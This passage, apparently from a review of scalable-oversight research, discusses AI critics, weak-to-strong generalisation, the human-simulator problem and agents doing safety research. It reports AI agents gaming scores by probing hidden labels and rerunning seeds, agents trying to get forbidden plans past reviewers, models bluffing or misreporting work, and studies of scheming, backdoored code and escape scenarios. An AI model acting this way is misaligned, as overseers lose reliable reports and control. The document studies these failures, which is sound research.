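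People might accept false criticisms, which would make a list longer without making it better, so the researchers had some writers plant a flaw that was hard to detect. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic. The writers judged 73% of the criticisms valid when reviewers worked alone and 71% when they had the critic's help. Since assisted reviewers made more criticisms, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and, by the same figures, invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

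The critic learned from the same pool of people it later assisted. It could usefully remind them of flaws they would recognise but had been too hasty to look for. There is less reason to expect it to point out a kind of flaw that the whole pool overlooks. Even with its help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain why, and saw no clear trend towards this gap closing in larger models.

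Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, used RLHF to train a code critic called CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one, so the researchers knew what a critic should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

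The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Nobody had planted those errors, so this is good evidence that a critic can find what actual reviewers miss. But the raters may have missed them through haste rather than a blind spot.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its longer critiques tended to include more real bugs but also more invented ones, so developers have to choose a balance. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone and reported fewer invented ones. Reviewers waste time when they check an invented bug, and may reject correct work if they accept the report without checking.

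Training critics on human ratings brings back the original problem, because a critic can earn a high rating for a criticism that merely sounds right. The inserted bugs limited this, since raters knew at least one real flaw in the program and could see whether the critique mentioned it. McAleese and colleagues thought that without inserted bugs, raters might struggle to check obscure claims. Critics trained without planted errors, as in the debate experiments, sometimes learned to bluff. But contractors can insert only bugs they can think of.

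### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly reject a piece of work but misidentify the flaw. To study such cases, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws*, five collections of difficult problems with expert assessments of the solutions. One collection contains 648 programs, about half of which have a bug. For each program, GPT-4 wrote one argument that it worked and one that it didn't.

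Expert programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments for the correct verdict. GPT-4 had often been told which side to argue, so this isn't its natural error rate. Still, a test that scored only the verdicts would have counted all 648 as successes.

Flaws in an argument are harder to find when its conclusion is right. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, human experts noticed that the verdict was wrong about 92% of the time and identified the error 59.6% of the time. When a flawed argument reached the right verdict, they identified the error only 26.4% of the time. Part of the difference may come from experts disagreeing about what counts as a flaw. The identification rates also depend on an AI model's judgment of whether two descriptions of a flaw matched.

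The reason behind a verdict matters because training can change the clues that reviewers rely on. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of programs with bugs but names the real bug in only half of those cases. In the other half, they reject the program because its code is untidy, as buggy code often is. If training teaches the model to write tidily, the same reviewer will reject only 40% of the programs with bugs. Testing the reviewer's verdicts before training would not have revealed this weakness.

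In recursive oversight, the next level acts on a helper's reason as well as its verdict. A helper might reject the transit proposal's budget because the steel price looks too low, when the actual mistake is leaving out the cost of land. The system then raises the steel price, and the next version passes with the cost of land still missing.

### When the overseer is much weaker

Recursive oversight can also work as a chain, in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent, and measured how skill in each role rises with general ability. They used these measurements to estimate how likely such a chain is to succeed for a given gap in general ability between the first overseer and the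 final opponent.

| Game | The overseer's task | Calculated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must expose the hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading both debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

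The points are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. A judge in Debate who guesses is right 50% of the time, so Debate's lead over the other results is smaller than it looks. Success fell further as the rating gap widened.

These figures already assume the best number of steps. Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but every step must succeed, and five steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time. Extra steps generally helped when the overseer had the advantage against an opponent of equal ability, but a single step was usually best when the opponent had that advantage.

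Engels and colleagues measured single games and calculated a chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step. In a real chain the steps may depend on each other, because a system approved by an overseer with a blind spot may have the same blind spot when it oversees the next system. The models were also role-playing on instruction and are now well over a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The scale of ability also partly measures approval, because it comes from people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

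The effect of ability differed between the games. In the main Debate experiment, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the saboteur more than the overseer, but only because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. They were no better at getting a working fault past the overseer.

### Reviewing a random sample in depth

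Critics and debaters direct attention to places where one of them claims to see a problem. In random deep review, developers instead pick outputs at random, including ones that have passed every check, and have stronger reviewers spend far longer on them. If 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong output. If the reviewers examine 300 outputs and find no errors, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain an error those reviewers would have caught.

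A fixed random sample also avoids a problem that arises when an auditor chooses what to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models training as a game between a solver and an auditor. The auditor gains points for catching a bad output and loses points for every check, with a further loss for a false alarm, when the output it checked was good. Suppose it gains 10 points for a catch, loses 1 for a check and loses another 2 for a false alarm (invented values). Checking then raises its expected score only while fewer than 75% of outputs are good. Above 75%, the auditor does better by not checking, which gives the solver less reason to be careful.

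Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by adjusting the rewards during training. In experiments with a small model, the adjustment reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%. They didn't test random review, but a sampling rate that developers fix in advance wouldn't fall as errors became rarer.

However, developers who check only a small share of outputs need a heavy penalty to deter errors. In this model, a bad output is no longer worthwhile for the solver when the chance of a check, multiplied by the difference in reward between passing and failing it, exceeds what the solver gains from the bad output. If developers check 2% of outputs, that difference must be more than 50 times the gain.

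All of this assumes that the deep reviewers can recognise the error. Agarwal and colleagues make the same assumption in their main analysis, which sets aside wrong audit verdicts. If the deep reviewers share the ordinary reviewers' blind spot, they will find nothing in 300 outputs whether 1% or 30% contain the error, and no penalty will ever apply.

Extra time helps with errors that ordinary reviewers were too rushed to catch. To catch the rest, deep reviewers need different evidence or a different method. They could run a program on many inputs instead of reading it, or work out their own answer before seeing the model's. In the transit example, the city could compare the system's old passenger forecasts with the number of people who later used those lines. But such evidence takes about ten years to arrive, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues wanted to use amplification for transit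 planning.

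## Does a stronger model copy the mistakes of a weaker supervisor?

Reviewers with better evidence are expensive, and on some tasks nobody has better evidence. Weak supervision keeps the same reviewers and relies on abilities the model already has. For example, a large language model may be able to identify 91 as not prime even if the person labelling its training examples thinks it is. The labels then only have to specify the task, and the model might do it better than the person who wrote them. But it might also learn to reproduce that person's answers, including the wrong ones.

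### How much a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Some of these weak labels were wrong.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

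When the student does better than its supervisor, this is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all of the supervisor's labels would have a PGR of 0.

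The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, as yes/no questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
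| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the ratings |

The reward modelling result matters most for RLHF. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF in its simple form will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people. But the "correct" labels in this task were human preferences, so even the ceiling model had learned any blind spots those people shared, and the experiment can't show whether a student would learn what the raters should have preferred. Burns and colleagues also didn't train a model against the resulting reward models, so we don't know how well those reward models would work under optimisation pressure.

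A higher PGR doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. In an experiment with image classifiers, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. A stronger student made fewer mistakes, reaching 64.2%, but its PGR was only 42% because its ceiling was 74.9%.

### Which mistakes remain

Suppose the student and supervisor from the first example, who are right 75% and 60% of the time, give the same answer to 75% of yes/no questions. Out of 100 questions, they must both be wrong on 20. The student has corrected half of the supervisor's 40 mistakes and made five new ones. If the supervisor reviewed the student's answers, it would accept 20 of the 25 wrong ones, or 80%. If the student's mistakes were independent of the supervisor's, the supervisor would accept only 40% of them. A student can therefore be much more accurate than its supervisor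 while most of its remaining errors are in the supervisor's blind spot.

Burns and colleagues found signs that stronger models copy the mistakes of weaker supervisors. With ordinary training, the stronger "student" models agreed with their supervisors more often than one would expect if they had learned only the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

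More training on weak labels can make a student worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels captured only about a third of this gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from a theoretical analysis, that developers should avoid training the student for too long.

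#### Giving weight to the student's own answer

The most successful remedy on the language tasks was a confidence loss, an addition to the training objective that rewards the student for sticking to its own answers. The student trains towards a mixture of two targets:

(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no.

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%. The confidence loss rounds the student's 80% up to 100%, and the target becomes 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%, so the student's estimate stays close to 80%.

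This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It helped less, or slightly reduced performance, when the two models were close in size. The formula preserves the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong, so it can only help if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor.

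### Random mistakes and predictable ones

Random label errors tend to average out, as in the earlier handwritten digits example. Burns and colleagues compared them with predictable errors by training simple classifiers on a set of science questions. The supervisor used some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all of its decisions. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. When the researchers instead made the same number of labels wrong at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

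They then added random errors to a supervisor's predictable ones. The student reached about the supervisor's original accuracy, so it filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

In the most extreme test, each question included the supervisor's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then copy its supervisor without learning anything about the task. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

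Human mistakes are often predictable. If raters prefer long or assertive answers, a student model can learn that preference from their labels. Large language models are also trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they may imitate people more easily than they imitate a small model. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results too optimistic.

#### Explanations from theory

Researchers don't agree on why students outperform their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several earlier explanations. The student may be able to represent more than its supervisor, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop before the student learns the supervisor's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a case of early stopping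 in which the student learns the parts of the labels relevant to the task and otherwise barely changes.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates the supervisor's error into variance, the random error that depends on its training sample, and bias, the systematic error. If the supervisor isn't optimally tuned and its error is mainly variance, a suitable student can always make errors fall faster as data grows. If bias dominates, this is possible only in some settings.

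Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. The simple students they study filter out the supervisor's errors that they can't represent, so only the remaining errors matter. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

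These four analyses concern simplified mathematical models, so they don't show how much of the error in human labels a language model would filter out.

Another approach is to discard labels that are likely to be wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a predictor that uses a weak supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether each label is correct. This doesn't carry over directly to human supervisors, because nobody can read their activations. Developers would need some other sign that a person's label is unreliable, and a reviewer who is confident despite a blind spot may give none.

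### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted footage. A complicated plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict footage from a camera that has been tampered with, the system must have predicted the tampering. The problem is how to get the system to report the tampering.

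Developers could add a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" and train it on simple cases where people know the answer. At least two kinds of component would pass this training. A direct translator answers from what the system has worked out about the vault, while a human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers are identical on the simple cases. If the diamond is gone and the system has tampered with the camera to hide this, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

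Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If the people who label the data sometimes miss a theft, the simulator reproduces their mistakes and fits the labels better than a model that answers honestly.

Christiano and colleagues argue that training could produce a human simulator, not that it necessarily would. They see no guarantee against this even with perfect labels, because a human simulator would do as well in training as a component that honestly reports what the model knows. They want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject this one because it could fail. The experiments with small supervisors offer some hope that copying a supervisor isn't always the easiest thing for a student to learn, though people may be easier to copy than small models.

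### Failures where the supervisor knows too little

A student's errors might also be concentrated on questions where its supervisor doesn't know the answer. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a weaker model's labels to train models to prefer harmless answers. They then added a conflicting goal, either a direct reward for harmful choices or training on examples of helpfulness. This made the students worse at choosing harmless answers, and the researchers looked at which judgements the students no longer got right.

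Yang and colleagues' "deception score" is the share of these losses that fall on questions the stronger model knows and the weaker one doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives that answer with at least 75% confidence. They found such losses in almost all their experiments. The problem grew with the difference in ability between the models, and placing an intermediate model between them reduced it only somewhat.

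A student can get a high score without intending to deceive. If questions that the student can answer and its supervisor can't make up 30% of the judgements the student could lose, random losses would also give a score of about 30%. Stronger students know more that their supervisors don't, so the score could rise with ability for this reason alone. Yang and colleagues might still find a score of 30% worrying, because they expected a student to give up its least certain judgements first. Either way, the supervisor can't notice losses on these questions.

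Using a more capable model as the supervisor may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Li and Cai cite it as finding that a student's gains depend on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the student's knowledge complements the supervisor's. If the two make the same mistake, the supervisor's label confirms it. A better supervisor could therefore give fewer wrong labels but also correct fewer of the student's mistakes.

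### Training without human labels

If human labels contain errors that a model might copy, developers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training examples. (The first author also led the 2024 study of models that mislead reviewers.) The method looks for labels that fit together:

1. It starts with a small number of examples, such as eight, and labels them at random.
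2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model considers most likely in view of all the others.
3. It resolves contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that both count as correct.
4. It keeps the new label if the whole set now fits together better. Early in the search it sometimes also keeps a label that makes the fit worse, so as not to get stuck.

The model then trains on the finished labels.

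| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Recognising true answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |

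The blog task is the best evidence that this method can exceed human supervision, because the answer key came from the bloggers themselves. Five people who tried the task were right only about 60% of the time. In the last task, the answer key was the majority verdict of four people. The model's own labels led to better predictions of that majority than labels from single annotators did, but this test can't detect an error that most people share.

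Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. But another reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison would miss errors that this model scored highly.

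Labels can be consistent with each other without being true. A typical person's beliefs are also fairly consistent, so the method could in principle find a human simulator, which reports what people believe instead of what is true. The high score on questions about common misconceptions is some evidence against this, although the models had probably read corrections of many of those misconceptions in pretraining.

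The method also requires the model to already have the right concept. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model had been given no information about this preference. Wen and colleagues say people would still have to check that a model interprets instructions as intended.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

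People who can't give the right answer may still recognise some wrong ones. A cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such verdicts, called complementary labels, to estimate how often an AI system is right.

For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist rejects it, they check whether the AI system chose it. Suppose there are four options and the system avoids the rejected one 90% of the time. When the system is wrong, it has a one in three chance of having chosen the rejected option, so it must be wrong about 30% of the time and right about 70%. In general, with *K* options and a share *q* of answers that avoid the rejected option, the estimated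 accuracy is

(*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2).

These labels contain less information than full answers, so in this example developers would need about 386 of them to estimate as precisely as they could with 100 questions with known answers.

The estimate assumes that the specialists' rejections are right. If 5% of the rejected options were correct, and these mistakes were unrelated to the system's own, the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%. A shared blind spot would raise the estimate, because a wrong option counts as a correct answer if the system chooses it and a specialist confirms it. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one, which open-ended research rarely provides. Within these limits, it lets people with narrow expertise test a system on questions that none of them could answer alone.

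### Testing on hard cases

Developers can also train a model on easy examples, where people's labels are reliable, and hope that it does well on harder ones. Burns and colleagues tested this easy-to-hard generalisation on chess puzzles with correct labels. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on average, and often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse, which the average alone would not show.

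On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty, though harder training examples generally improved the results. So easy-to-hard generalisation sometimes works, but success on easy cases is a poor predictor of success on hard ones.

Easy questions can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because both answer them all correctly. If a developer starts out thinking the two are equally likely, the odds are still even after a thousand correct answers. Now suppose the developer finds ten hard, independent yes/no questions with known answers, and a human simulator would have only a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the model gets all ten right, the probability that it is a direct translator rises to 99.9%, provided these are the only two possibilities. But a model might be a direct translator on chess and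 a human simulator on law, so the hard questions have to cover the subjects that matter.

Unlabelled examples can't replace these checks either. In an example by Li and Cai, each case has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor labels each case 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't represent *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. If the true answer is ½*u* + *v*, dropping *v* removes something correct, and the student does worse than the supervisor, with an average squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. If the true answer is −½*u* − *v*, dropping *v* removes a mistake, and the student does better, with an error of 8.25 against 11.25. The cases, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are identical in both situations, so it is impossible to tell from even unlimited unlabelled data whether the student has improved on the supervisor.

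Li and Cai find that a modest number of correct labels can be enough to decide how to weight several supervisors. In their analysis, the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how much their effects on the student differ, not on how complex the student is. But these labels have to represent the task the student will do. If experts can check only the easier part of that task, even many correct labels may leave the hard part untested.

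## What happens when AI agents do research that people cannot fully check?

Developers have started to give some AI safety research to AI agents, and experts can't directly check the hard part of this research. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argued that using agents this way could lead developers to release a dangerous system in good faith, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

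Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The current agents and human researchers study the new model together and produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the model, which then helps to assess its successor. People do a smaller share of the work each time. Bowkis and colleagues worry about an assessment that is confident but wrong.

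### What the argument rests on

One argument starts from the claim that safety research is full of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Since developers can't safely release an advanced system to see how it behaves, researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and readings of a model's internal activations. Somebody then has to judge how well a good result on the substitute predicts the deployed system's behaviour. Even routine jobs involve judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

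The evidence that people judge such things badly comes from the history of science, including the belief in the aether. It shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but it doesn't show how often safety researchers misjudge their tests.

The next premise is that agents trained on approval make the mistakes reviewers miss, for the reasons given in the earlier algebra. Bowkis and colleagues support it with cases of AI systems writing convincing but false proofs, overselling unfinished work and cheating on impossible coding tasks. These cases show that agents make errors and sometimes misreport their work, but not that the errors are hard to see.

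Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model can read the name and infer that it is being tested. Models can also recognise authorship from subtle clues in a text, so they could recognise a test from details that no reviewer would think to check. But some unfamiliar errors are easy to spot, and anyone who looked at that file name would see the problem. Whether reviewers miss more unfamiliar errors than familiar ones is an open question.

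Agents also work faster than people, so even at the same error rate they would produce more errors in total, and reviewers would have less time for each result. Decades of research support the claim that hurried people rely too much on machines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews this research and argues that overseeing agents also makes people worse at oversight. If developers then train agents on reviewers' weaker verdicts, the problem could reinforce itself.

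Future safety research may depend on arguments people can't follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use concepts people don't have. This premise has the least data behind it.

Finally, Bowkis and colleagues argue that we can't rely on trial and error to correct these mistakes. Physicists could be wrong about the aether without causing harm until someone ran the right experiment, but if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may find out only when a deployed system causes harm. How much this matters depends on how failures first appear. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users could see the fault while it was still fairly mild. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about a system that behaves well in every test and then does something that can't be undone.

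### Ten studies with one assumption in common

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but a calculation with invented ones shows how much a shared assumption can matter.

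Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous before anyone studies it. Each of the ten studies misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and always clears a safe one. All ten clear this model. If *m* is the probability that all ten would miss a dangerous model, the remaining risk is

*m* / (1 + *m*).

If the studies are independent, *m* is 0.3^10, and the remaining risk is about 6 in a million.

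Now suppose that the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case all ten studies miss the danger. Suppose also that when the assumption holds, each study misses a dangerous model 22% of the time, so its overall miss rate is still 30%. Then *m* is almost 0.1, and the remaining risk is about 9%. That is roughly 15,000 times the first answer, even though each study is as reliable as before.

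Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the assumption. Ninety more studies that rely on it would leave the risk at 9%, while one study that doesn't, with the same 30% miss rate, would cut the risk to about 3%. So a developer with ten favourable results should usually look for a different kind of evidence before asking for more studies like those ten.

The usual statistics don't show the danger well. The correlation between any two studies' errors in this example is only 0.26, lower than in Kohli's panel of nine AI judges. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, the ten studies are equivalent to three independent ones, which would leave a risk of 2.6%. The true risk is more than three times as high, because it depends on how likely all ten studies are to be wrong at once, and an average correlation doesn't determine that.

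Some dependencies don't appear in pairwise correlations. If you toss two fair coins, then the first result, the second result, and whether they match are three facts, any two of which are independent but together determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other in this way, and that the dependencies can change suddenly when a new model gains an ability that researchers in many studies had assumed it lacked.

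Agents add sources of correlation that human researchers don't have, such as identical weights and training on the same reward model. Developers could make the dependencies easier to follow by asking an agent to pick the few studies that matter most, but they would then have to trust its choice. They would also have to estimate the chance that a widely held assumption is false (10% in the example), which is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

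### What research agents have done so far

Three studies from 2026 gave agents real research problems. They differ in how much of the result anyone could check.

#### Raising a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents research weak supervision. The agents had to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and were scored on how much of the performance gap they recovered. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

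The researchers kept the correct labels from the agents, who could only submit predictions and receive a score. The agents found ways around this. They picked the five test examples they were least sure of and changed the prediction for one at a time, checking whether the score went up, which revealed the right label. They avoided relying on the weak supervisor by choosing the most common answer on maths problems, which was often right, and by running the code on programming problems. They also tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best.

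Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, though they recognised them afterwards using an answer key and full records of the agents' work. When they patched one trick, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours. Testing on unfamiliar data was a poor safeguard, because methods that exploited patterns in the maths and programming data also scored well on the harder problems set aside for the test.

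Since the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 97% is probably too high. Trying the methods elsewhere gives better evidence. The best one also worked on the maths and programming datasets, while a second worked only on maths. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the half-point improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's own preferences well enough.

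Wen and colleagues could at least understand the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results.

#### Fixing known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used stronger agents and stricter checks. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train one fault out of a small model. The ten faults included sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks per fault, but never learned that the researchers had kept another benchmark hidden. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

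For all ten faults, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods generally also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and in automated audits, where the model faced open-ended scenarios over several turns. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

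Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, and one agent called this "just a lottery" in its notes. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cases afterwards, so any trick the model doesn't recognise as cheating could have passed every stage. The researchers also note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

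The study also offers some evidence on correlation. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. If such a technique had a defect that the benchmarks didn't measure, nearly all the attempts would share it. Teams that explored more widely didn't get better scores, so an agent rewarded for its score has little reason to try something different, even though variety would help a safety assessment. In the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, giving each agent a different starting direction kept the ideas varied and improved the results, so developers can probably make the attempts more varied.

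#### Answering an open question

Both of those projects had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when data has changed. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

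Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones within hours. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The same mistake would be serious in a safety assessment, where an agent could run a few tests, find no scheming and conclude that there is none.

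*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a broader evaluation of research agents, likewise concludes that they currently work more like engineers improving a given system than like independent researchers.

The reviewers easily saw what was wrong with the papers, which is evidence against the idea that agents' research already looks better than it is. But they had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI system had written the papers. An ordinary reviewer has a few hours and often less expertise. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, so they can't estimate how often such a reviewer would be fooled. The agents' work was also visibly poor, so the study provides little evidence about more capable agents whose work looks good.

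### Is human research any better?

Human researchers make mistakes, follow fashions and want reviewers to like their papers, and peer review doesn't catch everything. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

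Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also has undetected errors, so their argument depends on whether errors in agents' work are more numerous or harder to find. None of the three studies measured either. To compare the errors, researchers would have to know the right answers and give reviewers human and AI papers on the same questions without saying which is which. It also isn't certain that human ideas are more varied. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an AI judge scored ideas for novelty, giving the agents' winning methods for two of the faults 39 and 42, and the human ideas 36 and 41. But these scores measure how much the ideas differ from existing work, rather than from one another.

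A different objection is that much safety research can be tested like any other science. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical work, so we should be similarly optimistic about safety research that resembles it. He is more worried about work that experiments can't test.

The results so far fit this view. Agents did well where they had a score, and the researchers could check much of the agents' work. If agents took over that kind of work, people would also have more time for the rest. The objection is weaker against the last step of the argument, where someone has to decide what the test results together imply about a new system. Chen and colleagues make no claim about that step, and say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

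#### AI reviewers

AI systems can read far more than people can, and they catch real mistakes. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that a code-fixing agent corrected 14 hidden bugs on its first pass. One of them would have left a job meant for eight processors running on just one for more than ten hours. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported results. AI reviewers also raised many of the criticisms the human experts later made.

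The agents made poor use of those reviews. They added caveats where they needed a new approach, and gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but its usual verdict of "weak reject" was milder than the experts'. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether that reviewer would have accepted a good one.

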